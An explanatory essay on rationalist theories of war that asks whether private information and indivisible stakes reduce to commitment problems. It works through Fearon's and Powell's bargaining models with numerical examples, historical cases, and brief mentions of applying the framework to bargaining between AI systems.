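# Do all rationalist causes of war reduce to commitment problems?

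## Why rational parties fight: the puzzle and three explanations

Rationalist explanations of war are accounts of why two parties would fight when each acts in its own interest and understands the losses fighting will bring. Political scientists and economists developed them for states, and some researchers now use them to think about how bargaining between AI systems might fail. Because war destroys things, there is almost always some settlement that both sides would have preferred, and an explanation must identify what kept them from agreeing on one.

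In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) named three obstacles to a peaceful deal. A party may have private information about its own strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it. A party may be unable to commit to the deal. Or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) argued that the third obstacle is really a case of the second. One could go further and try to show that private information is also a commitment problem. If that worked, every war between rational parties would result from an inability to make promises others can rely on.

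The choice of remedy depends on which view is right. If every such war comes down to a commitment problem, a way to make promises binding would be enough to prevent it. If private information is a separate cause, parties that could commit perfectly might still go to war, and they would also need a way to show each other what they know. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay about states racing to build superintelligent AI, treats the causes as separate and so proposes two remedies: more transparency about AI capabilities, and ways for states to commit to not misusing them. It rates commitment as more important and warns that transparency could backfire if a state learns something that alarms it. The question also matters for AI systems themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that earlier work on mutually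 transparent computer agents showed how conditional promises can make cooperation possible when nothing is hidden, but neglected private information. That omission would matter little if private information were itself a commitment problem.

### The inefficiency puzzle

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and the war destroys a fifth of the prize, so the winner takes 80. War is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to B. Any split that gives A more than 48 and less than 68 leaves both sides better off than war, since B then keeps more than 32. These splits form the bargaining range, and its width equals the 20 that the war would destroy.

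More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *d* be the fraction of the prize that war destroys. In Powell's model, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B, so the bargaining range runs from *p*(1 − *d*) to *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. Fearon subtracts a fixed cost from each side's expected winnings, which gives a range from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In both models, a range exists whenever war is costly.

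A's potential gain from war is not enough to explain why war happens. Suppose A holds only 30 of the 100 today and expects 48 from war. A prefers war to peace on present terms, and Fearon complains that much of the older literature stopped there. But B can raise A's share to 48 and keep 52, which is more than the 32 it could expect from fighting. Fearon makes a similar complaint about anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Anarchy means that nothing stops a state from attacking, but it does not explain why two states would fight over something they could divide with less loss by agreement.

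Why do rational parties fight when some settlement would leave all of them better off than fighting? Powell calls this the inefficiency puzzle. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) pose the same puzzle in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better. They count a conflict as costly when there is some outcome that every agent involved prefers to the one that came about.

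### What the argument assumes

Fearon derives the bargaining range from a short list of assumptions. The parties are rational, and each acts as a single decision-maker that bears the costs of its own wars. (He sets aside leaders who collect the gains while soldiers and citizens pay, though he thinks such cases very important in practice.) Both sides lose something by fighting. Beyond that he needs three things:

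- There is a true probability that A would win, and the parties know that there is one, even if they guess differently at its value.
- Neither party likes gambling for its own sake, so each would take a sure half of the prize at least as gladly as a coin flip for all of it.
- The parties can divide the prize as finely as they like.

The assumption about gambling matters because if A enjoyed risk enough to value a 0.6 chance of 80 above a sure 68, no split could satisfy both sides. Fearon doubts that many leaders are like this, since a ruler who kept taking such gambles could expect to lose the state eventually. He allows that Hitler may have been an exception.

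A bargaining range is a set of possible deals. To predict that the sides will reach one, the standard models also assume complete information, meaning that every side knows the others' strength, costs and options. Suppose B makes A a single offer, which A can accept or reject by going to war. B knows that war is worth 48 to A, so it offers 48 and A accepts. If A makes the demand instead, it asks for 68 and B accepts. Whoever makes the proposal gets the 20 that peace saves, and neither case leads to war, provided that both sides keep to the settlement.

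### Private information

Private information is something one side knows about its own strength, costs or resolve that the other side does not. Suppose A could be one of two types, weak or strong, and B cannot tell which. A weak A wins a war with probability 0.6 and a strong A with probability 0.9, so war is worth 48 to a weak A and 72 to a strong one. If B offers 72, both types accept and B keeps 28. If B offers 48, a weak A accepts and B keeps 52, but a strong A fights and B can expect only 8 from the war. The low offer gives B more on average whenever B puts the chance of a strong A below about 55 per cent, so a rational B may knowingly run a large risk of war. If war does follow, both sides would have preferred any settlement that gave A between 72 and 92.

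A strong A would like to announce its strength, but a weak A would make the same announcement, because if believed it would raise B's offer from 48 to 72. B therefore learns nothing from it. Fearon proves a version of this for his own model. When talk is costless and the side making the demand does not choose it at random, announcements do not change the demand or the risk of war. He also argues that ignorance alone cannot explain war, because two sides that both want to avoid the losses of war have a motive to share what they know, and rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. His explanation therefore requires both private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. A party can sometimes prove its resolve through a costly act, such as mobilising troops, that a weaker party would hesitate to imitate. But such acts often work because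 they create a real danger of war.

His main example of disagreement about strength is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. These estimated probabilities of victory add up to far more than 1. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and it knew how far reform and training had improved its own little-tested army. Russia was confident in its position and made no real concession over Korea or Manchuria in the proposals the two governments exchanged in 1903. Japan could hardly correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

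Fearon himself questions how often hidden strength matters. If it mattered often, diplomatic records should show leaders lowering their estimates of their own chances of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, and he knows of no clear instance. Leaders much more readily revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight.

### Inability to commit

A commitment problem can arise even when neither side has private information. A settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because at least one side would later break it and nothing can stop that side from doing so. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both know this, so neither can trust a truce. The prospect of future dealings doesn't make a truce safe, because whoever trusts wrongly may not survive to retaliate.

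Parties in this position need a self-enforcing agreement, one that each side does better by keeping than by breaking. Such an agreement may not exist even when there is a bargaining range. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first but only 0.4 if B does. A surprise attack is then worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 to A and 0.6 × 80 = 48 to B, and no split of 100 gives both sides at least that much. Both would prefer a 60–40 split to a war in which they attack at once, where A's chance of winning is still 0.6, but each would do better than the split by attacking first.

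Fearon doubts that the advantage of surprise is often large enough to eliminate every enforceable bargain. He gives more weight to preventive war, in which a declining side attacks because a rising one cannot credibly promise to stay moderate once it is strong. A similar problem occurs when the disputed territory is itself a source of military power. His possible example is the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. He had just forced the Baltic states to accept Soviet bases. Both sides might have preferred a limited transfer to war, but Stalin could not make the limit believable. Fearon offers this explanation only as a possibility, and notes that private information also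 hindered the talks.

### Indivisible stakes

Issue indivisibility means that the disputed good must go entirely to one side, or that the parties can divide it in only a few ways. If the whole prize of 100 must go to A or to B, A's share is either 100 or 0, and neither falls between 48 and 68. The side left with nothing would rather fight, since A expects 48 from war and B expects 32. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, which only one prince could take. The dispute over which prince that would be was the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian war.

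Fearon accepts the logic of this explanation but finds it the weakest of his three. Most international disputes involve several issues, so a state that gives way on one can get something back on another. States can also pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Even where only two outcomes are possible, the parties could take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts among families. Two claimants to the Spanish throne could in principle have alternated. Nobody seems to have proposed this, which Fearon attributes to convention and domestic politics rather than to anything inherent in a throne. Nationalism likewise made it harder for later leaders to trade land as seventeenth- and eighteenth-century rulers had.

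He also notes that some disputes only look indivisible. When a small piece of land would greatly strengthen whoever gets it, its owner may refuse to give up any of it, and this can look like a belief that the land can't be divided. He again attributes the refusal to the inability to commit. By the end of his introduction, he has dropped indivisibility from his main explanations, writing that there are "really only two ways" to explain war between rational, unitary states.

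### What Powell claimed in 2006

Powell also arrives at two explanations, but for a different reason. Fearon sets indivisibility aside because he thinks real disputes are rarely indivisible, though he grants that it could explain a war if they were. Powell argues that it could not. Parties that cannot split a prize could still hold a lottery for it with the same odds as war, and both would gain by avoiding the destruction, but they have no way to hold the loser to the result. He concludes that there are "two, not three rationalist approaches" to the puzzle: informational problems and commitment problems. He classes risk-loving parties and large first-strike advantages as commitment problems by the same reasoning.

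The title of Powell's article suggests a broader thesis than the text contains. He defines a purely informational problem as one in which states fight solely because of asymmetric information (one side knows something the other does not) and would be at peace if they had complete information. In a pure commitment problem, states fight even though they have complete information. These definitions treat the two as separate causes, and Powell expects many real conflicts to combine them. Most of the article uses complete-information models, but he says he does this to isolate one cause for study and that readers should not take it as discounting the other.

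Powell does criticise informational accounts. After a few years of war both sides usually understand each other well, so hidden information is a poor explanation for long conflicts. The usual informational models also imply that a state which fully understood its opponent would always concede enough to avoid war. Powell thinks this misreads the approach of the Second World War, when Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. These criticisms concern how much private information explains, and they don't show that the wars it does explain are really caused by commitment problems. Powell acknowledges this in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, where he calls the turn towards commitment a research "bet". He notes that no theorem supports it and that there are models in which private information causes lasting inefficiency.

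Powell also does not claim that there are certainly only two explanations. In a footnote to the 2006 article, he reports Fearon's suggestion of another, coordination failure, in which peace and war are both stable outcomes and the parties end up at war. Powell finds this explanation weak without a theory of why they would end up there. The later chapter also mentions agency problems, where the people who decide on war have different interests from the people they act for.

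Other writers who use the framework also treat information problems and commitment problems as separate causes. In the interview *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen* (Wiblin and Harris 2022), the economist lists uncertainty and commitment problems separately and leaves out indivisibility. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats information and commitment problems as distinct sources of conflict between humans and AI systems. The difficulty of measuring what an AI can do contributes to information problems, while shifts in power contribute to commitment problems.

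The stronger claim, that private information is also a commitment problem, therefore needs its own argument. In the example with a weak and a strong A, every settlement holds once A accepts it, yet B may still prefer to offer 48 and risk a war. Anyone who blames that war on a missing commitment has to say which promise the parties could not make and when they would have had to make it.

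## What "commitment" and "reduce" can mean

Blaming a war on a missing commitment means claiming that some promise would have prevented it. But parties can promise different things, and a party that can bind itself in one way may be unable to do so in another. "Reduce" is also ambiguous. Someone who says private information reduces to a commitment problem may mean that binding agreements would remove it as a cause of war, or only that nobody could make binding agreements at the time.

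### Four things a party might bind itself to

The most familiar promise is to keep a settlement. If B gives up land in return for peace, A must not try to take more later. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, give the Munich Agreement of 1938 as a notable failure of such a promise, since Hitler went on to invade Czechoslovakia.

Commitment can also be ex ante, meaning that a party accepts a procedure or a division before it knows its own strength. In the earlier example, war is worth 48 to a weak A and 72 to a strong one. Suppose A is about to test the weapon that will decide which it is, and both sides put the chance of a strong result at 40 per cent. Before the test, A expects 57.6 from war and B expects 22.4, so they could sign a treaty that gives A 60 whatever the test shows. A strong A would regret signing but could not withdraw.

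One side could also promise not to exploit what the other reveals. Rebels might prove their strength by showing who pays for their weapons. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) points out that the government could then block the money, so the rebels would first need a promise that it won't.

Finally, a party can bind itself to a demand or a threat. For example, B offers A 48 and makes itself unable to raise the offer or to avoid fighting if A refuses. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of commitment a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". A government might make one by sending troops into disputed land when it could not withdraw them without humiliation.

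Parties may be able to sign enforceable treaties without having the chance to sign one before they learn their own strength. Suppose a court could enforce any treaty between A and B, but A has already seen the result of its test. The parties now have only interim commitment, because A can refuse any treaty after learning its own strength, and a strong A will refuse the 60 that it would have accepted a week earlier. Baliga and Sjöström study private information under this assumption, with parties that can sign binding treaties but cannot negotiate one before each knows its own type. Early commitment does require enforcement, however, since an early treaty is useless if A can leave it after a good test.

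Enforceable treaties don't stop one side from exploiting what it learns in negotiations either. If B learns from the talks that A is weak, B can break them off before signing anything and attack. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), whose work Baliga and Sjöström describe, found a solution that needs no promise from B. A mediator hears both sides in confidence and recommends terms that conceal part of what each side told him, so neither can base an attack on the concealed information.

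A state may be able to commit to a threat without a court to enforce it. Schelling's example is the Soviet occupation of Eastern Europe after the Second World War. Moscow's commitment to defend the territory was credible because it would have lost a great deal of prestige by retreating. But the prospect of that loss does not make a promise to advance no further more believable.

The power to hold to a demand can even cause a war that an ex ante treaty would have prevented. Suppose A and B signed nothing before the test, and B must make an offer without knowing the result. At these odds, the low offer of 48 still gives B more on average than the safe offer of 72 (34.4 against 28), so B makes it and a strong A refuses. B now knows that A is strong and would much rather concede 72 than fight for an expected 8, but it has bound itself to its offer. One could blame this war on the lack of a treaty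 or on the fact that B was able to bind itself. If a mediator had proposed 72 for A and 28 for B, and neither side could make a counter-demand, both types of A would have accepted, and so would B, which expected only 22.4 from war. Not every dispute has a split that works like this. Jackson and Morelli mention a strand of bargaining theory, going back to John Nash, in which the ability to commit is a source of conflict because two sides can bind themselves to incompatible demands.

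### Three senses of "reduces to"

When someone says that some cause of war, X, reduces to a commitment problem, the claim could be any of these:

- Removal: the wars that X causes would not happen if binding agreements were available.
- Presence: whenever X causes a war, the parties were also unable to commit.
- Shared mechanism: X leads to war by the same steps as a recognised commitment problem does.

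The removal claim is incomplete without an account of what the agreements would bind and when the parties could make them. In the example, a treaty signed before the test prevents the war, but the power to enforce agreements made after the test does not, because B still prefers to gamble on the low offer.

The claim that a commitment problem is present in every war is nearly trivial for wars between states. No outside authority reliably enforces agreements between states, so they have this problem in peace as well as in war. As Fearon argued about anarchy, a condition that is always present cannot explain why two particular states fought and others didn't.

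The lack of a court to enforce agreements can also be present without causing the war. In the earlier war between B and a strong A, a split of 75 for A and 25 for B would have held without a court, provided that neither side gains by striking first and no shift in power is coming. A would keep to the split because war is worth only 72 to A, and B would keep to it because B expects only 22.4 from fighting, even while unsure of A's type. They failed to reach this settlement because B was gambling that A was weak.

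If the presence of a commitment problem were enough to reduce an information problem to a commitment problem, the same test would also reduce most commitment problems to information problems. As Powell acknowledges, some private information is likely to accompany commitment problems too.

### Powell's warning about a catch-all label

In his 2006 article, Powell acknowledges that if the inability to commit leads to war in a different way in each case, and the cases share only anarchy, then his own key term, "commitment problem," is largely a "catch-all label" with no theoretical value. He therefore looks for a few mechanisms that each explain many wars, and he argues that three of the commitment problems Fearon described all cause war through large, rapid shifts in power.

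Powell also describes a mechanism that needs no such shift. Two states may be able to deter each other indefinitely but find the armies ruinously expensive. If war would permanently destroy 20 per cent of their combined resources, and they spend 25 per cent on arms every year, at least one of them would do better by attacking, provided both are patient enough. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower told his Secretary of State he worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work but doubted that the country could keep paying for it.

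*Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) adds a mechanism in which the balance of power never changes. A side that expects to lose may still fight if it holds a lot during the war and cares mostly about the near future. The paper opens with the Sri Lankan civil war, which began in 1983 and lasted a quarter of a century. The Tamil Tigers lost, but for more than two decades they held territory with its own capital, courts and bank.

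Suppose that a weak and impatient rebel group would hold 80 of a prize of 100 while the fighting lasted, and would then have a 10 per cent chance of winning everything. Each side loses 5 a year by fighting. The rebels give 70 per cent of their weight to the war years and 30 per cent to what follows, so war is worth 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 10 = 55.5 to them. The government gives only 20 per cent of its weight to the war years, so war is worth 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 90 = 75 to it. No fixed division of the 100 can satisfy both sides, because together they would need 130.5. Both would gain from a deal in which the rebels keep 80 for as long as the war would have lasted and then hand over all but 10. But the government knows that, when the date came, the rebels would rather fight than hand it over. The problem disappears if the two sides are equally patient, if wars end at once or never end, or if each side's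 wartime share matches its chance of winning.

Spaniel and colleagues call this a commitment problem but place it in a "unique subclass" that needs its own analysis. The promise that fails is to give up land on an agreed date. In Eisenhower's case, the missing promise would be to disarm and stay disarmed. In a preventive war, the rising side cannot promise to remain moderate. One can call all of these commitment problems because a binding agreement would remove each of them, but they lead to war through different steps and would need different arrangements to stop it.

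The label "commitment problem" can be stretched even further, to cover agency problems between leaders and citizens. Jackson and Morelli treat these as a separate cause of war, but remark in a footnote that one could see them as "some sort of commitment problem", since the citizens cannot write a contract that aligns the leader's interests with theirs. The separation is justified because the missing contract is between a leader and a population, and a biased leader can choose war even when perfectly enforceable treaties with the other country are available.

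Informational explanations can be just as flexible. Powell cites a result by the economists Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere that almost any behaviour in bargaining games with private information is consistent with some equilibrium. Theory alone will therefore seldom rule out an informational account of a war. Powell concludes that the choice between informational and commitment explanations may depend on which mechanism fits a set of cases better.

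The claim of a shared mechanism is the strongest of the three and the hardest to establish. Powell makes this kind of claim when he traces preventive wars, first-strike wars and wars over strategic territory to shifts in power. But his lottery argument about indivisible stakes is a removal claim, and it doesn't depend on a shift in power.

### Two lawsuits

Powell compares a dispute over indivisible stakes to a lawsuit that binding arbitration would settle. Suppose two firms dispute a contract worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning at trial and would pay 10 in legal costs, so each expects 40. Arbitration with the same odds and a negligible fee is worth 50 to each. Both will want it if the loser has to accept the result, but if the loser can still go to court, arbitration only postpones the trial.

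Now suppose the claimant privately knows that it has a 90 per cent chance at trial, because a witness will support its story, but only in court. A trial is worth 80 to the claimant. An arbitrator who cannot hear the witness would give the claimant even odds, worth 50, so the claimant refuses arbitration even though the award would be binding. The two can't settle either, because a defendant who thinks the odds are even will pay at most 60 to avoid a trial. Telling the defendant about the witness won't change its estimate much, since a claimant without one could tell the same story. If the defendant knew the true odds, it would pay up to 100, and the two would settle above 80.

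Enforceable awards prevent the first lawsuit but not the second. An arbitration clause in the original contract, signed before either firm could know who would have the stronger case, would prevent both. An arbitrator who could question the witness would also prevent both, but in that case the claimant's problem was proving what it knew rather than finding a promise it could rely on.

The presence test goes wrong in the second lawsuit whether or not courts enforce awards. When they do, an inability to enforce awards can't explain why the claimant refuses arbitration. If courts stopped enforcing them, that inability would exist, but the claimant would still refuse for the same reason as before. The two lawsuits also have different mechanisms. In the first, a firm would accept arbitration and then back out after losing, while in the second, a firm with a strong case won't enter arbitration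 at all.

Powell's comparison includes a condition that excludes the second case. He says arbitration appeals to both parties as long as their chances are roughly the same as they would be in court. His formal version meets this condition by assuming complete information, so that both sides put the same odds on each outcome. Extending the argument to private information requires something to replace that assumption.

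### Who holds the full unification

Powell stops short of the full unification, which would make private information a commitment problem too, and so do two surveys. Jackson and Morelli come closest in tone, calling commitment problems "probably the single most pervasive reason for bargaining failure". Yet they list them as one cause among five and say that private information can lead to war even where agreements are enforceable and credible. They also expect the two causes to produce wars of different lengths. Without enforcement, a war may continue until one side wins or the costs become overwhelming. Where agreements are enforceable and only information is lacking, fighting reveals who is stronger, and the parties can then settle. Jackson and Morelli do not test this expectation against data, but it would make little sense if both causes worked in the same way.

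Baliga and Sjöström reject the unification more directly. They begin their survey by stating that war can still be a calculated risk even when the parties can write and enforce any contract. They add that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the parties are unsure enough about the balance of power and the losses from war are small enough.

Powell credits a 2004 discussion by the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner as a source for the lottery argument. That argument concerns indivisible stakes and does not reduce private information to a commitment problem.

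The best argument for full unification relies on ex ante commitment, where the parties bind themselves before learning their own types. Baliga and Sjöström concede in a footnote that if this were possible, they would not need one of their central conditions, that each type must do at least as well from the agreement as from war. They assume it is impossible. Someone who drops that assumption can say that private information causes war only because the parties did not sign a treaty early enough. That is a removal claim, and it holds only if there was a time when both sides could negotiate and neither yet had private information about itself.

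## Shifting power: the standard commitment problem

Theorists most often discuss the commitment problem behind preventive war, in which a declining side attacks a rising one even though neither has any private information. Powell expressed this old explanation as an inequality that shows how large and how fast a shift in power must be to make war certain. Some critics reply that such wars depend on hidden information after all. If they are right, commitment problems reduce to information problems.

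### Powell's inefficiency condition

Suppose A and B share a province that yields revenue worth 1 every year. A is the rising side and B the declining one. Both value next year's revenue at δ times this year's, where δ < 1 is the discount factor, so the whole stream is worth *V* = 1/(1 − δ).

Powell assumes that the two sides can divide this year's revenue but cannot bind themselves to any division of later revenue. Either side can start a war, which destroys part of the revenue stream and gives the rest to the winner permanently. War therefore lets a side secure an expected share of future revenue. Let *W*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) and *W*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) be what A and B can each expect from a war that begins in year *t*.

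To keep B from attacking in year *t*, A must give it at least *W*<sub>B</sub>(*t*). A can hand over all of this year's revenue, which is 1. It can also promise B some of the later revenue, but B will believe only part of that promise. From next year A could get *W*<sub>A</sub>(*t*+1) by fighting, so it will never accept less than that for itself. The most that B can count on from peace is therefore

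1 + δ[*V* − *W*<sub>A</sub>(*t*+1)].

B attacks if *W*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) is larger than this. Since 1 + δ*V* equals *V*, the same condition can be written as

δ*W*<sub>A</sub>(*t*+1) − *W*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) > *V* − [*W*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) + *W*<sub>B</sub>(*t*)].

The left side is the one-year increase in what A can secure by force. The right side is the surplus that peace preserves, which is the value of the whole stream minus what A and its opponent could together expect from fighting over it. Bargaining fails when the increase is larger than the surplus.

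For example, suppose war destroys a fifth of the revenue, δ is 0.95, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 this year to 0.7 next year and stays there. The whole stream is worth 20, of which 16 would survive a war.

| Outcome | Worth to B (declining) | Worth to A (rising) |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Best peace B can get without commitment | 9.36 | 10.64 |
| Binding promise of 0.6 a year to B | 12 | 8 |

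In the second row, B gets all of this year's revenue and, from next year, everything except the 11.2 that A could then get by fighting. This is worth 1 + 0.95 × 8.8 = 9.36 to B, less than the 11.2 B expects from war now. In Powell's inequality, the shift is 0.95 × 11.2 − 4.8 = 5.84, which is larger than the surplus of 20 − 16 = 4.

Both sides would prefer the third row to war. Any binding promise that gave B between 0.56 and 0.76 a year would be better for both than fighting. But once A is strong, its remaining 0.4 a year is worth only 8, while a war is worth 11.2. A would therefore break the promise, and B knows this in advance.

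### How fast is too fast

If A's rise took longer, B could collect more before A became strong. Suppose A's chance of winning still rises from 0.3 to 0.7, but in equal steps over five years. B could take all the revenue in the meantime and end up with about 11.33, slightly more than it expects from war. If the rise took four years, B could get only 10.88 and would attack.

Powell's inequality is sufficient for war, but war can also happen when it doesn't hold. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.5 next year and 0.7 the year after, neither increase is larger than the surplus. Yet the most B can get from peace is 9.89, so it still attacks.

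The sides' bargaining power matters too. The figures so far are calculated as if B gets every concession A can credibly make. In a later model by Powell, the rising side makes all the offers and never concedes more than the declining side could get by fighting. Under that rule, even a fall in B's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.65 would cause a war in the example. B could get 11.2 by fighting now, but only 10.88 in today's terms by taking 1 this year and terms worth 10.4 next year.

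The problem arises partly because A cannot pay B enough at once. With the original one-year shift, A is short by 1.84. If someone lent A that amount to pass on to B, A could repay the loan and still have 8.8, more than the 4.8 it expects from war. Powell notes that access to capital markets or foreign aid would ease the problem like this. A would then need to be able to commit to repaying its lender, but would not need to be able to commit itself to B.

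The same inequality applies to conflicts within a country. Powell uses it to interpret the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's work on coups. During a recession, a rich elite loses little by overthrowing a democratic government. The poor majority would like to prevent this by cutting taxes on the rich, but one year of low taxes isn't enough to deter a coup, and the majority will raise taxes again once the recession ends and the threat passes. The elite expects this, so it seizes power during the recession.

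### Growth, surprise and strategic ground

In Fearon's account of preventive war, the shift in power comes from outside the bargaining, for example because one economy grows faster than the other. When both sides are very patient, Powell's inequality simplifies to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. War is certain if this inequality holds. If war destroys a fifth, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

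A first-strike advantage has the same effect, even though neither side is growing stronger. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to attack first. In the earlier first-strike example, A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.8 if B holds back and A attacks first. This 40-point shift is well above the threshold of 25 and comes entirely from B's decision to wait.

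In a 1996 conference paper that Powell describes, Fearon found that disputes over strategic territory need not lead to war. Land such as the Golan Heights makes its holder stronger, so each concession invites another demand. This can give the side losing ground a reason to fight early, before it becomes too weak. But as long as small pieces of land change the balance of power only slightly, the stronger side never asks for enough at once to make war worthwhile.

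Suppose B holds half the land, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and a war would reduce B's payoff by a fixed 4. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, fighting is worth 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6 to B. A demands one per cent of the land. If B gives it up, it has 0.49 this year and could fight next year for 0.49 × 20 − 4 = 5.8. That is worth 0.49 + 0.95 × 5.8 = 6 today, the same as fighting now. Because A cannot commit to stopping, it can make a similar demand every year after that. B loses land each time but never has a reason to fight, so A's inability to commit does not cause a war.

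The result changes if control of one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, sharply changes each side's chance of winning. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in that chance can lead to war if the sides are patient enough. Powell traces this to the assumption that war has a fixed cost, which becomes negligible next to an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fraction *d* of the stream, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause war, which is again 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth. He thinks jumps that large are less plausible.

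Fearon's result also requires both sides to care equally about the future. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) shows that war is possible again if one side is more patient and power depends steeply on territory. A patient declining state wants a lot of land now to protect its later position, but an impatient rising state won't give up land today, even though its growing strength would let it recover the loss later.

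Powell extends the idea, more loosely, to rival factions within a state. In this report's first example, A wins with probability 0.6 and war destroys a fifth of a prize of 100. Suppose whichever faction governs A keeps 90 per cent of what A has, and the current rulers have a 50 per cent chance of staying in office if there is peace and a 90 per cent chance if they win a war. They would prefer peace only if a settlement gave A about 79 or more, but B will concede at most 68. The rulers would accept less if the opposition could promise them a larger share after they lost office, but a treaty between A and B would not include that promise.

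### Why the war ends

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account explains how wars start but not how they end. In the standard model, a war solves the commitment problem by eliminating one side. But by their count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. If B attacked because it could not trust A, and A still exists when they make peace, something must have changed to make A's promises credible. They report that Gartzke took this difficulty as a reason to think every rationalist explanation of war needs incomplete information, and they try to show that he was wrong.

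In their model, two sides, each with its own resources, dispute a prize. In each period they can bargain, and then each decides whether to attack. A battle uses up both sides' resources and may cause one side to collapse. A side that attacks while its opponent is not fighting runs no risk of collapse in that battle, so making peace means giving up the advantage of surprise. Neither side has private information.

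Peace lasts only if each side expects a surprise attack to start a long and costly war. But neither side can credibly threaten to fight such a war when both know they will want to settle at the first opportunity. A surprise attack then risks only a few battles, and the possible gain may be worth that risk.

In their example, each side starts with 30 and the prize is worth 12. Each side loses 1 in every battle, and each battle carries an 18 per cent chance that one of them collapses. The two sides fight twelve battles and then make peace if both are still standing. By then the total, including the prize, has fallen from 72 to 48, so there is less to gain from another surprise attack. If they divide what is left equally, each has 24, although either could have kept 30 by giving up the prize at the start. The chance that both survive twelve battles is only about 9 per cent, so even here most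 wars would end in a collapse.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that large, rapid shifts in power are necessary for war but not sufficient. In their example, the advantage of surprise stays the same throughout, yet peace is possible in only some periods. This is consistent with Powell's inequality, because he measures a shift by what each side can secure over the whole future, and that changes as resources run down. Their version of his inequality still guarantees fighting whenever it holds, but in the example it holds for only the first five periods. The later battles happen because neither side can commit to punishing an attack severely enough.

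Their answer to Gartzke works best for wars that start because one side fears a surprise attack. If B attacks because A's economy is growing faster, it is less clear that destroying resources on both sides will make A's later promises believable.

### Bargaining over power itself

If A's growing strength would provoke a war that A doesn't want, A could offer to stay weaker. In the example with the province, suppose A gives up enough weapons to keep its chance of winning next year at 0.57 instead of 0.7. B can then get about 11.34 from peace, more than the 11.2 it expects from war. A can still expect about 8.66, compared with 4.8 if they fight now.

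Chadefaux proves a general version of this. Two states with complete information bargain over both territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. If they can divide those resources as finely as they like, they never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been. A has already given up the means to exploit its strength, so it does not have to promise to behave well once it is strong.

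Chadefaux finds many historical cases of states bargaining over power. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five countries and required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. France and Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority in 1951 so that neither could rearm unnoticed. These cases show that such bargains are possible, but it is hard to know how many prevented a war. Chadefaux adds that many bargains leave no record, since a state that expects trouble may decide not to arm. That is plausible, but it makes his account harder to test.

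He also describes conditions under which such bargaining fails:

- Some sources of power come in large units. A state's first nuclear weapon changes the balance so much that giving it up may be too large a concession, while keeping it leaves the other side too afraid.
- Money can buy weapons as well as comfort. A growing state may have to sacrifice prosperity itself to reassure a rival, and Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economy to calm its neighbours.
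- A state that disarms to satisfy one rival becomes weaker against the others.
- Leaders may pay a high price at home. After the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval agreement in 1930, someone tried to assassinate him. A later leader may also rearm.

Chadefaux assumes that each side knows exactly what the other has, so private information plays no part in these failures, and his theorem does not reduce commitment problems to information problems. But it does raise the question of what happens when one side can arm in secret.

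### When arming is hidden

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rivals can see the investment, they can threaten to attack before it is complete. The state then has no reason to begin, and peace prevails. If the investment can go undetected, the state may try to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Knowing this, the rivals may attack even without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

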